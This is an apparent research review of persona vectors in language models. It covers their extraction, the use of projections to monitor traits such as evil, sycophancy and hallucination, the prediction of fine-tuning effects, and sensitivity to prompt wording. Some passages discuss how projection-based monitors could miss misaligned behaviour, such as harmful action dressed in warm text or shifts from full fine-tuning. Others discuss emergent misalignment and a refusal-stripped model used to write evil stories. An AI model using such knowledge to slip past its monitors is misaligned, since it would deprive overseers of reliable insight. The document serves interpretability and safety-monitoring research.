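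*Persona Vectors in Games* uses the same wording to measure coherence when steering towards altruism, but the wording is less of a problem there because altruism doesn't require inventing facts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid the conflict with a rubric that covers only whether the text is intelligible and makes sense in context. A cleaner test of the hallucination vector could combine that rubric with questions about things that don't exist. Zeng and colleagues, for example, ask for the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy. If there is no such paper, an answer that lists its main points is a hallucination however well it reads, and the coherence score can measure the writing separately.

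## Does projection onto the vector measure the trait?

Researchers can also test a persona vector without changing the model's activations. They project the activations onto the vector and check whether the model shows more of the trait when the projection is higher. If it does, the vector can be used to monitor the model as well as to steer it.

In Anthropic's version of this test, the model answered various questions under system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The team projected the activations from before each response began onto the trait's vector. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, high projections predicted responses that showed the trait.

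Anthropic suggests using such readings to catch jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and gradual drift over a long conversation. The announcement describes the test only for system prompts, so it doesn't show how well projection detects gradual drift. Outsiders can't record the activations of closed models, so *Nautilus Compass* (2026) proposes a detector for them that works from the text of the prompts.

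### Differences between prompts and between responses

The announcement presents the result as a scatter plot, with a colour for each system prompt and a dot for each question, but gives no correlation coefficient. Even a high coefficient would be ambiguous. Suppose there were only two system prompts and three questions:

| System prompt | Projections | Trait scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discourages the trait | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 5, 0 |
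| Encourages the trait | 7, 8, 9 | 90, 85, 80 |

The correlation between projection and trait expression is 0.93 over all six responses, but only because the projection shows which prompt the model received. Under either prompt alone, the correlation is −1, so the response with the highest projection shows the least of the trait.

A developer who can read the system prompt can already see whether it tells the model to be evil, so projection is more useful if it can also predict which responses to an ordinary prompt will show the trait. To test this, researchers could subtract each prompt's average projection and average trait score from the values for its individual responses, then correlate the differences. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report this correlation.

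Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write system prompts to express a trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level, and projected the activation at each prompt's last token onto the trait's vector. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variance in projections across prompts for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34% for hallucination.

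These figures are probably a little too high, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best average fit on the same prompts. They also measure what a prompt requests rather than how the model responds. No model answered any questions in this test, so a prompt requesting extreme toxicity counted as a 5 even if the model would have refused.

Shorter prompts also gave larger projections than longer ones with the same meaning. Karny and colleagues suspect that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but they describe the score as using only the last token, so there is probably another explanation.

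The user's question also affects the activations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three forms of sycophancy by running about 950 situations under a prompt for each form and a neutral prompt. Activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 both for two personas in the same situation and for one persona in two different situations. These nearly equal similarities seem to show that most of the activation is common to every prompt. The paper concludes that the situation accounts for most of the variance, but in that case two activations from the same situation should be clearly more alike than two from different situations.

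The trait makes only a small difference to the raw activation, so the paper subtracts the activation for the neutral prompt in the same situation before comparing personas. A monitor could do something similar, but it would have to process every message a second time.

There is some evidence that projections can classify individual responses. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, computed a sycophancy direction by contrasting roles such as "flatterer" and "yes-man" with roles such as "critic" and "skeptic", and a deception direction in the same way. They used projections onto these directions to classify responses from five sycophancy datasets and five deception datasets that they hadn't used to compute the directions. They found what they describe as "non-trivial" transfer in two small Llama models.

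Their sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Classifiers trained on raw activations from one cluster worked well on that cluster and poorly on the other, which suggests that a single sycophancy score could miss some kinds of sycophancy. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of a dataset's instructions from differences between responses to the same instructions.

Most of these comparisons rely on a judge or on labels. *Persona Vectors in Games* also records the model's decisions, such as how many dollars it shares in the Dictator Game, which gives a more concrete measure to set beside the projection and the judge's score. A model could sound generous in its writing and still keep the money, and only the recorded decision would show this.

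### Turning a projection into a trait score

A raw projection has no natural zero. If most of the activation is common to all text, a projection of 2 means little without a reference point. Ma and colleagues' method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, uses the positive and negative responses as reference points to estimate how much of a trait the model shows under a neutral prompt.

They average the activations of responses to positive, negative and neutral prompts, and have a judge score the positive and negative responses. They then calculate how far along the persona vector the neutral average lies:

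c = ((neutral mean − negative mean) · v) / (v · v)

The coefficient c is 0 at the level of the negative responses and 1 at the level of the positive ones. The trait score lies the same fraction of the way between the judge's two average scores:

trait score = negative score + c × (positive score − negative score)

In the earlier three-number example, the negative mean was (1, 1, 1.5) and the vector was (1, 0, 2.5). Suppose the neutral mean is (1.2, 1, 2). Subtracting the negative mean leaves (0.2, 0, 0.5), and the coefficient is (0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5)/(1² + 2.5²) = 1.45/7.25 = 0.2. If the judge's scores average 5 for the negative responses and 85 for the positive ones, the trait score is 5 + 0.2 × (85 − 5) = 21.

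Any contamination in the vector also affects the score. In that example, the first number tracked evil and the third tracked length. Suppose the neutral answers are no more evil than the negative ones but as long as the positive ones, with a mean of (1, 1, 4). The coefficient is then 6.25/7.25 = 0.86, and these harmless but long answers get an evil score of 74.

The method also assumes that the trait score rises in a straight line between the two reference points. Ma and colleagues justify this with an assumption of local linearity, that a small step δ from an activation h changes the score g by an amount proportional to the step's component along the vector:

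g(h + δ) = g(h) + a⟨δ, μ⟩ + ε, with |ε| ≤ L‖δ‖²

Here μ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, a and L are constants, and ε is the error. The bound on the error grows with the square of the distance, so the assumption gives the weakest guarantee over large distances. The method has to cover such distances because it interpolates all the way between the negative and positive responses.

Neutral responses may also lie far from the line between the two averages. A neutral mean of (1.2, 9, 2) would still get a score of 21, because the calculation ignores the second number. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and limit the coefficient to between 0 and 1, which prevents impossible scores but doesn't make the others more accurate.

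They tested the method on five standard personality traits, using ten sets of prompts for each type of variation. The table gives some of their results when the questions varied, with the standard deviation across the ten sets after each average. The third column is for a judge scoring open-ended answers:

| Model | Trait | Judge | Interpolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Extraversion | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
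| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreeableness | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Conscientiousness | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Neuroticism | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The interpolated scores are more stable, sometimes by a lot. This is partly expected because a weighted average of two scores usually varies less than a single score. The positive and negative prompts also explicitly specify high or low levels of the trait, which probably leaves less room for variation.

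A stable score can still be inaccurate, however, and the two methods differ by 20 points for neuroticism in Llama. In that model, interpolation moved four of the five scores towards the middle of the scale. This would happen if the judge's score barely changed near either end of the vector and rose steeply in between, rather than rising in a straight line as interpolation assumes. Ma and colleagues say their main claim is lower variance, not correct absolute scores.

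### Dialogue from fictional characters

Geng and colleagues ran a test that depends much less on the pipeline's own materials. They took quoted lines of 256 fictional characters from Wikiquote and ran them through Qwen2.5-7B. None of the characters had appeared in the prompts used to extract the vectors. Volunteers on a personality quiz site had rated all of the characters, so the correct answers came from people rather than a language model.

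For each character, they averaged the layer-20 activations over the quoted text and computed the Pearson correlation between this average and each trait vector. Like cosine similarity, this correlation doesn't depend on the length of the activation. Each character then had a profile of 385 numbers, one for each trait scale, which they correlated with the human ratings of the same character.

The median correlation across all 385 scales was 0.33, and the correlation was positive for 95% of characters. On 195 scales chosen beforehand because the model's vectors matched the structure of human ratings especially well, the median was 0.40. Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* reached 0.77 on these scales. The agreement is moderate, but the vectors came from first-person answers to invented scenarios, and the quoted lines contain almost no explicit trait words.

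To check that the agreement wasn't due to chance, Geng and colleagues shuffled the traits 10,000 times, and no shuffle matched the observed median. But the agreement could still come from a profile that most characters share. If people rate most characters as more brave than cowardly, and most dialogue also projects towards "brave", nearly every character will show some agreement. Comparing each profile with other characters' ratings would show how much of the agreement is specific to the character.

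The failures suggest that the profiles do vary between characters. On the 195 selected scales, 7% of characters had negative correlations, and Geng and colleagues found that this happened each time because the projection reflected how the character talks rather than what they are like. Little John's blunt lines made him look cold and self-interested, although people see him as a warm companion. Aladdin looked studious and disciplined because of his clever talk.

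This could be a serious problem for monitoring, because a model that writes warm, reasonable text while doing something harmful might also project as warm and reasonable. But Qwen was only reading these lines, and when a model writes its own response, its activations may contain more information about what it will do than the text reveals.

### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

Projection can also show whether fine-tuning has changed a model's character. Researchers give the model the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, then project the difference in average activations onto the persona vector. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the original finding was that persona vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. In a separate experiment, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that larger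 shifts along the evil vector were associated with higher evil scores after fine-tuning.

Whether projection measures the trait may depend on the fine-tuning method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* discusses a 2026 result for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, moved the activations along the persona direction. The cosine between the activation shift and the persona direction shrank as the number of added weights increased, and it was negative with full fine-tuning on the same data. A monitor based on projection could therefore miss a change in behaviour that doesn't move the activations along the persona direction.

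The same paper cites another result, which suggests that the direction is relevant to full fine-tuning after all. Steering a model away from the persona direction during training raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. Anthropic had instead added the vector during training to limit the trait.

Anthropic also used projections to predict the effects of training data before any training took place. The score for each example is called the projection difference, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, restate as

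projection difference = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the answer the model would give on its own, and a is the activation for each prompt-answer pair. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training on a flattering answer should change little if the model would have flattered the user anyway.

To test the score on real data, Anthropic used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between people and language models. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples with high or low projection differences and on random examples. Models trained on the high examples showed more of the trait than those trained on random examples, and models trained on the low examples typically showed less. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose the data by projection and then observed the effect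 of training on it.

The pattern held after a language model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Projection also flagged some less obvious data. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored highly for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination, possibly because the model learns to fill in details that the user never gave.

Kowal and colleagues tested the score independently on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of their four datasets was half harmless and half bad. The bad half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in maths problems, depending on the dataset. They ranked the examples within each dataset, removed the top or bottom ones, and retrained the model.

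They compared the projection difference with influence functions, a method that takes more computation and uses gradients to estimate how each training example affects the model. Projection did better when the training data resembled the questions in the final test, as the medical advice and opinions data did for evil. It was less reliable than influence functions on the maths mistakes. Anthropic, by contrast, reported that projection predicted well which *datasets* would induce which traits, and those datasets also included maths mistakes. Telling a bad dataset from a harmless one may be easier than ranking the examples within a dataset.

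Kowal and colleagues' mathematics suggests why unfamiliar data causes trouble. In simplified form, an example's influence on the trait is

influence ≈ v · (M g)

where g is the change in activation that the training example calls for, and M describes how an update on that example carries over to the test question. The projection difference sets M to the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the change carries over intact. That is more plausible between two requests for advice than between a maths problem and a question about revenge.

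The projection difference is much faster than influence functions, taking 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples rather than 1,161. A simpler method, which projects only the training answer and not the model's own, took 57 seconds. It sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, but it did best on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by people. A model trained on all of OpenAssistant had an evil score of 2.3 out of 100, while one trained on the 5% that this method ranked safest had a score of 0.8. Both models scored 67 on a test of multi-turn conversation.

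### Showing projections to users

Karny and colleagues built an interface that shows people, before they start chatting, how their system prompt projects onto eight persona vectors. The results appear in a circular chart with a wedge for each end of each trait. The researchers rescaled the scores using prompts that asked for each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible.

In one test, 80 people each designed a chatbot for emotional support and, before chatting with it, predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the projections for 11 of the 15 trait labels that could be analysed. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and funny than the projections indicated, and less sycophantic and serious.

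Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but they compared people's predictions only with projections. Someone who rates a chatbot's empathy at 8 out of 10 may not take 10 to mean the most empathetic prompt possible, so part of the gap could come from the scale. For empathy, predictions and projections correlated at 0.68, which suggests that people could tell more empathetic prompts from less empathetic ones.

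Participants who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. They also trusted their chatbot more than the control group did (5.60 compared with 5.13). But they revised their prompts no more often, ended up with similar chatbot personalities, and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. Greater trust without better understanding is risky, especially for traits such as hallucination, where the projection fitted the requested level poorly.

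One participant's experience suggests that the chart can still give a useful warning. They asked for truth and honesty, the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritising these traits, and the chatbot then gave false information. Karny and colleagues saved all the conversations, so a judge could score the replies to see whether the participants or the projections were usually closer to what the chatbots did.

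## How much does the vector change when the prompts are worded differently?

Two researchers extracting a vector for evil will rarely use the same wording. They may define the trait differently, phrase the system prompts differently, use different models to generate them, or elicit the trait through different forms of text, such as conversations or stories. The effect of the form of text has been tested most directly. The best evidence on phrasing comes from adding character names to the prompts and from an older extraction method. One study changed the generator model but compared only behaviour. No published study seems to have rewritten a trait's definition and compared the resulting vectors.

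Vectors differ somewhat even when the wording stays the same, because each extraction uses a different sample of responses. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors with a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into simpler components), redrew its contrasting examples from the same pools. In Gemma-2-2B, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors averaged 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy. Changing the judge has a similarly small effect on persona vectors. A cosine of 0.9 or more between vectors from two wordings would therefore be about the highest to expect.

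### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an evil vector from the final OLMo-3-7B base model in three ways. Their standard method starts with a third-person description of a character named Alex. The second uses dialogues. The model reads a few short everyday conversations that show how Alex talks, then a new one that stops before his next turn. The third uses stories. The model reads example stories and then continues from a neutral situation, such as someone gaining access to a large amount of private information.

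The three sets of prompts differ in form, phrasing and the models that helped write them. The descriptions state what Alex is like, whereas the dialogues and stories only give examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro converted the descriptions, and GPT-5.1 drafted the dialogues. Leading models routinely refused to write the evil stories, so a version of Llama-3-8B modified not to refuse drafted those. The researchers then edited the dialogues and stories by hand. Because all these differences occur together, the comparison is a good test of how far a vector can move, but it gives little evidence of why.

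The published cosines between the vectors are 0.47 for descriptions and dialogues, 0.48 for descriptions and stories, and 0.43 for dialogues and stories. Each comparison is between a vector filtered by one judge and a vector filtered by another.

Small samples could explain part of this, especially for dialogues, where the filter kept only 14% of the response pairs, compared with 28% for stories and 72% for descriptions. Suppose we repeated the extraction of two vectors, and let r₁ and r₂ be the cosines between each original and its repeat. Random error then multiplies the true cosine between the two original vectors by about √(r₁r₂). If we assume 0.95 for descriptions and a pessimistic 0.7 for dialogues, an observed cosine of 0.47 corresponds to a true one of about 0.58, still far from 1. The story vector is also hardly any closer to the description vector than the dialogue vector is, even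 though the filter kept twice as many pairs from stories.

Despite the low cosines, the vectors work on each other's test sets. The table gives the average evil score without steering, then the number of points each vector added:

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
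| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three pooled | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

Only the dialogue vector's effect on stories fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.064).

The form of the test matters more here than the form of the extraction. Averaged over the three separate vectors, steering added 21.9 points on dialogues but only 5.4 on stories. Using the same form for extraction and testing gave no advantage. The average gain was 11.9 points when the forms matched and 12.3 when they differed.

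That second result doesn't hold in Apertus-8B, the other open model Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested. There, the average effect was 21.9 points when the forms matched and 13.6 when they didn't. The dialogue vector was particularly weak on stories, at 5.3 points compared with 21.3 for the story vector. The cosines were below 0.5 in both models, so a user can't tell from a low cosine how much of the effect will carry over to other text.

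The vectors also reduced coherence by different amounts in OLMo. On descriptions, the story vector added less evil than the description vector, but the text was much more coherent (78.2 versus 58.7). The story vector might have added as much evil with a larger coefficient.

The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the steered texts that scored above 50 into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister:

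- **Instrumental evil:** harm as a means to an end.
- **Threatened egotism:** attacking someone after a challenge.
- **Idealism:** harm justified by a moral cause.
- **Sadism:** harm for pleasure.

Instrumental evil was the most common kind of evil with every vector. The description vector produced more threatened egotism than the others, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, however, the dialogue vector produced more sadism, so how the form of the text affects the kind of evil seems to depend on the model.

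It's also hard to predict from a description's wording which kind of evil the vector will produce. In the published positive description, Alex's only goal is other people's suffering, and he finds satisfaction in the pain he causes. That sounds like sadism, yet the description vector mostly produced instrumental evil. The test questions may partly explain this, since harming others is an obvious means to an end when the question is about getting ahead in a career.

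### How two different directions can both steer

In a residual stream with about 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so a cosine of 0.47 is about thirty times what chance would give. But if both vectors have length 1, one has a component of length 0.47 along the other and a larger component, of length √(1 − 0.47²) = 0.88, perpendicular to it.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, and only the first affected how evil the text is. The description vector could be (1, 1.06, 0) and the dialogue vector (1, 0, 1.06). Their cosine is 1/(1 + 1.06²) = 0.47, but adding either one makes the text more evil by the same amount because their first numbers are the same. Each has a cosine of 0.69 with (1, 0, 0), the direction for evil alone. In general, if two vectors each have a cosine of 0.69 with a common direction and their remaining components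 are orthogonal, their cosine with each other is 0.69², or about 0.47.

This example is probably too simple. The unshared parts of the real vectors seem to affect the text, since the vectors produce different kinds of evil. Besides evil, the shared part could include gloom or anything else that evil descriptions, dialogues and stories have in common.

### Why steering can't single out one vector

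Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can't determine a unique steering vector. Their proof concerns small changes. Let o be the model's logits, which are the scores it gives to each possible next token. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each logit changes when each number in the residual stream changes slightly. To a first approximation,

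o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

If Jw = 0 for some nonzero vector w, then J(v + w) = Jv, so adding w to the steering vector v doesn't change the output. The same is true of every multiple of w, so infinitely many vectors steer identically.

The proof's stated assumptions are that the network is smooth enough for the approximation to make sense, that the prompts vary enough for different levels of the trait to produce different activations, and that steering can affect the output.

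These assumptions are mild, but they don't guarantee that w exists, which requires a direction that affects no logit. A model has many more possible tokens than dimensions, so every direction could have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have very little effect, which makes the equivalence approximate. J also changes with the prompt, so the same w would have to have no effect for every prompt, which the proof assumes without justification.

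Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support the claim less than they appear to. To estimate how much of the activation space is inert, they recorded activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied appreciably. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found about 60 such directions out of 4,096. But 200 activations can't vary in more than 200 directions, so at least 95% of the space would look inert in any model with 4,096 dimensions. A lack of variation along a direction also doesn't show that pushing the activations along it would have no effect, and they acknowledge that they didn't verify this connection.

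They also added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness, and found negligible differences in the trait scores. However, the added vectors always had length 1, whatever the steering vector's length. If the steering vector had length 10, the sum would have a cosine of 0.995 with the original, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising.

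In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector. Adding it changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector had, so these directions did affect the output. They stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the logits more. But replacement moves the activation √2 times as far, so the change from adding a perpendicular vector would be about 29% smaller even if its direction were not special. In Qwen2.5-3B, the change was 27% to 33% smaller.

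For sentiment in Llama, the difference of means and the direction in which the activations vary most had a cosine of −0.54, yet steering with either one gave similar sentiment scores. Perhaps vectors that point in such different directions can have similar effects, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

The algebra is still a reason for caution, but the different kinds of evil suggest that rewording a prompt does more than add inert directions to the vector.

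A single set of prompts can also give more than one useful vector. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) used the original pipeline's paired instructions to compute two sycophancy vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one from the last prompt token and one from the response average. When they used each vector to reduce sycophancy on 300 held-out questions, the prompt vector closed 54.5% of the gap between responses to sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions, and the response vector closed 21.0%.

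Using both vectors closed 74.9% of the gap, almost the sum of their separate effects. The vectors therefore seem to affect largely different parts of the behaviour, although the two interventions also used different layers and token positions. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also gave the model a sycophantic instruction but replaced the activation's component along the response vector with its value under the non-sycophantic instruction. This reproduced less than a third of the change in behaviour that the non-sycophantic instruction produces, so most of an instruction's effect on sycophancy evidently happens outside that direction.

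### Changing the generator

Feng and colleagues had four different models write the contrastive system prompts for their personality vectors. They extracted a set of vectors from Llama-3-8B with each model's prompts and scored the steered model on PersonalityBench, a benchmark for personality control:

| Generator model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.28 |
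| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct | 8.93 |

Prompting the model for the personality scored 8.39, and activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, scored 8.20. Feng and colleagues conclude that the pipeline doesn't depend on a leading model as the generator. Even the smallest generator produces usable vectors, but its advantage over prompting is 0.54 points, less than half of the 1.21 points with Claude. The choice of generator therefore matters more than it seems from the scores, which look similar.

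The scores are also weak evidence of whether the vectors point the same way, and Feng and colleagues report no cosines between them. In the three-number example, the vectors (1, 1.06, 0) and (1, 0, 1.06) would score the same on a test of evil. An average over several personality dimensions can be even less informative, because one vector may improve while another gets worse.

A lower score may reflect a shorter vector rather than a change in direction. A small generator may write weaker instructions, which produce less extreme responses and therefore a shorter vector. Feng and colleagues don't rescale their vectors, so a shorter vector in the same direction would steer less at the same coefficient. Anyone who has the vectors could distinguish these explanations by computing the cosines between them and their lengths, which takes almost no time.

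### Trait words and character names

Geng and colleagues compared three ways of phrasing the system prompt. One named only the trait, such as "cunning". Another named only a fictional character with that trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, and the third named both.

To evaluate the vectors, they used volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. For every pair of traits, they calculated how closely the ratings for one trait followed the ratings for the other, and how strongly the two trait vectors correlated. If people rate most cunning characters as ambitious, for example, the vectors for cunning and ambitious should also be similar. They then correlated these two sets of numbers across all pairs:

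| System prompt names | Match with human ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Trait only | 0.635 |
| Character only | 0.707 |
| Trait and character | 0.775 |

These figures cover the 220 traits for which all three versions gave a usable vector, so they exclude some traits that the model refused to play.

The trait word alone therefore recovers much of the structure in human trait ratings. Adding character names seems to improve the match, but part of the improvement may come from the design of the test. For each end of a trait scale, Geng and colleagues used the five characters whom people had rated as most extreme. Cunning characters tend to share other traits, and the vector for cunning will include these as well. The human ratings contain the same associations between traits, so the match can improve even if the vector becomes less specific to cunning.

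Related traits can also share characters. The final 385 scales have 3,850 character slots but only 877 different characters, so each character appears on more than four scales on average. Two vectors built from the same characters will tend to be similar for that reason alone. The figure for trait words alone is the safer estimate because it avoids this problem.

Geng and colleagues also computed several directions for the same trait, each from a different pair of characters. They paired the highest-rated character with the lowest-rated, then the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Two directions for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595. Correlation and cosine are almost identical for these vectors. Each direction came from at most 30 responses per character, so some of the disagreement is probably random error.

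For comparison, directions for two different traits had a median correlation of 0.003. This median makes the gap look wider than it is, because which end of a scale counts as positive is arbitrary, so strong positive and negative correlations between related traits cancel out.

A better comparison is with the typical size of the correlation between different traits, ignoring its sign. Geng and colleagues report that their trait vectors vary along the equivalent of about 5.16 equally important dimensions. If the vectors have similar lengths, this implies a typical correlation of about 1/√5.16 = 0.44. That estimate is for vectors averaged over all the characters, and it would be lower for single pairs. Even so, a cosine of 0.5 or 0.6 between two versions of a vector is less reassuring when cosines between different traits are often nearly that large.

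### Changing the definition

A new definition of the trait could change the vector more than any of these, because everything the generator writes depends on it. For example, Su and colleagues define a sycophantic response partly by excessive praise and validation, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues' definition doesn't require praise.

The wording of a trait definition matters because a short definition can fit several forms of the trait. *Gotta Catch them all* hypothesizes three modes of sycophancy, each with its own personality profile. All three involve flexibility, a readiness to accommodate other people. The first adds gentleness, dependence on others and a lack of prudence, the second adds liveliness and insincerity, and the third adds anxiety. Anthropic's "insincere flattery" fits the second mode best, but a definition about adjusting one's beliefs could fit any of the three.

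A steering test might not reveal that a definition has drifted towards a neighbouring trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* cites a finding by Shah and colleagues (2026) that a persona's agreeableness correlates with its sycophancy at up to 0.87. A vector for agreeableness may therefore raise sycophancy scores too, even though someone can be agreeable without misleading anyone.

Researchers could test the effect of the definition directly by writing several definitions of one trait, running the pipeline a few times with each, and checking whether vectors from different definitions have lower cosine similarity than vectors from repeated runs with the same definition. They would also need to score all the steered responses with the same rubric, so that the judge doesn't score each vector's responses against the definition used to extract it.

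### The same average from different answers

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt for contrastive activation addition, the older method that uses pairs of multiple-choice answers. Each type combined up to three ingredients: an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and the answer appended to the question. Braun used each type to extract vectors for 36 behaviours from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

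Two vectors for the same behaviour had a cosine similarity between 0.07 and 0.86 with each other, depending on which types of prompt produced them. Small samples don't explain the low values. With the standard prompts, a vector from 150 examples usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 examples. When the prompts had an instruction and no appended answer, ten examples were enough to give a very stable vector for most behaviours.

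No type of prompt steered clearly better than the rest on average, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy with the others. But Braun found that steering made the answer that shows the behaviour less likely, relative to the alternative, on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the type of prompt. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

Vectors from different prompt types also failed on different questions. For some pairs of prompt types, one vector tended to work well on the questions where the other worked badly. Replacing a vector with one extracted from reworded prompts can therefore change the effect on many individual answers while leaving the average almost unchanged.

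Braun concludes that vectors for some behaviours are unreliable mainly because of how the model represents those behaviours, so better prompts can't fix the problem. In support of this, the same behaviours produced unreliable vectors with every type of prompt. Vectors were also less reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed in inconsistent directions, which suggests that no single direction fits those behaviours well.

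These percentages may not carry over to persona vectors. Braun tested one model on multiple-choice questions and used the standard prompt format for every test, which may have favoured vectors extracted with that format. The persona pipeline pools several phrasings and averages over whole responses, which could make its vectors more reliable. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results for evil also vary widely between answers.

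### What a careful user can do

Pooling several phrasings is the simplest precaution, and Geng and colleagues' figures suggest how much it helps. If the directions for a trait share one component and are otherwise unrelated, a correlation of 0.595 between two of them means that each correlates at √0.595 = 0.77 with the shared component. An average of five would correlate with it at 0.94. This assumption fits their data fairly well, since it predicts a correlation of 0.71 between one direction and the average of the other four, and they found a median of 0.747.

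Pooling different forms of text should help for the same reason. If the three evil vectors share one direction and are otherwise unrelated, each has a cosine of about 0.7 with that direction, and their equally weighted average has a cosine of 0.85. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' pooled vector did not steer better overall than the vectors from single forms, which may mean that the parts the vectors don't share also contribute to evil.

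The combined vector came from pooling all the responses that passed the filter, so it didn't weight the forms equally. If each form started with the same number of pairs, descriptions supplied 63% of the total. A user can avoid this by computing a vector for each form, rescaling the vectors to the same length, and then averaging them. The unequal version was still fairly dependable. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, it was never the weakest of the four vectors on any form of text in either model, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, it was the weakest on descriptions in OLMo.

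Users should also report the cosines between vectors from different wordings. To make these easier to interpret, they could add the cosine between repeated extractions with the same wording, which shows how much of the difference is random, and the cosine with a related trait's vector, which shows whether the vector is specific to its trait. For evil, impoliteness would be a useful comparison because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the two vectors developed in parallel during training.

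The steering test should include a type of text that wasn't used to extract the vector. Holding out questions isn't enough, because the Apertus results show that a vector extracted from dialogues can work well on new dialogues but have little effect on stories. It also helps to read some of the steered responses, since sadism and ruthless ambition can get the same evil score.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of where sycophancy comes from in training, extracts a sycophancy vector using contrastive activation addition. It confirms that steering with the vector can both raise and lower sycophancy before using it to measure training data. As a robustness check, it extracts a second vector from 300 different questions, balanced so that the sycophantic answer isn't usually the same letter. It also repeats the analysis with vectors from the base models and reaches the same conclusions.

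Before steering, a user can gauge how reliably the vector will work on individual answers by checking whether the examples agree. The vector is the average of many individual differences, so it is shorter when they point in opposing directions and partly cancel. In Braun's study, the individual differences were on average about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. When this ratio is high, steering will probably fail on many questions.

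After steering, the user can count the questions on which the trait score moved the wrong way. Each question needs several responses with the vector and several without, because the model chooses its words partly at random and will sometimes score lower by chance.

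## When does the pipeline fail to give a usable vector?

The pipeline computes the vector from responses that the target model writes itself, so the model must show the trait when instructed to and leave it out when instructed not to. The vector is the difference between the average activations for these two sets of responses, so the pipeline cannot compute it if the judge's filter leaves either set empty.

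Whether a set ends up empty depends partly on how many responses the researchers generate. Suppose a model shows the trait in each response to a positive prompt with independent probability p. The chance that none of n responses shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2% and the usual 100 positive responses, that chance is about 13%, and the expected number of usable responses is two. With the 1,200 responses that Lu and colleagues generated for each role, the expected number is 24. Generating more responses can therefore provide enough usable ones when the model rarely shows the trait, but it doesn't help if the model never shows it.

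Even when both sets contain enough responses, the resulting vector may not strengthen the trait, either because the model already shows it or because steering has little effect.

### Refusal

The clearest case of an empty set is the trait "evil" in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues found that the model refused to write positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so they had no evil responses to average. They did get a working direction for evil from a related model, so the empty set doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b lacks one.

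Refusal depends on the model as well as the trait. In the same study, Qwen3-8B did produce evil responses, and steering with the resulting vector worked.

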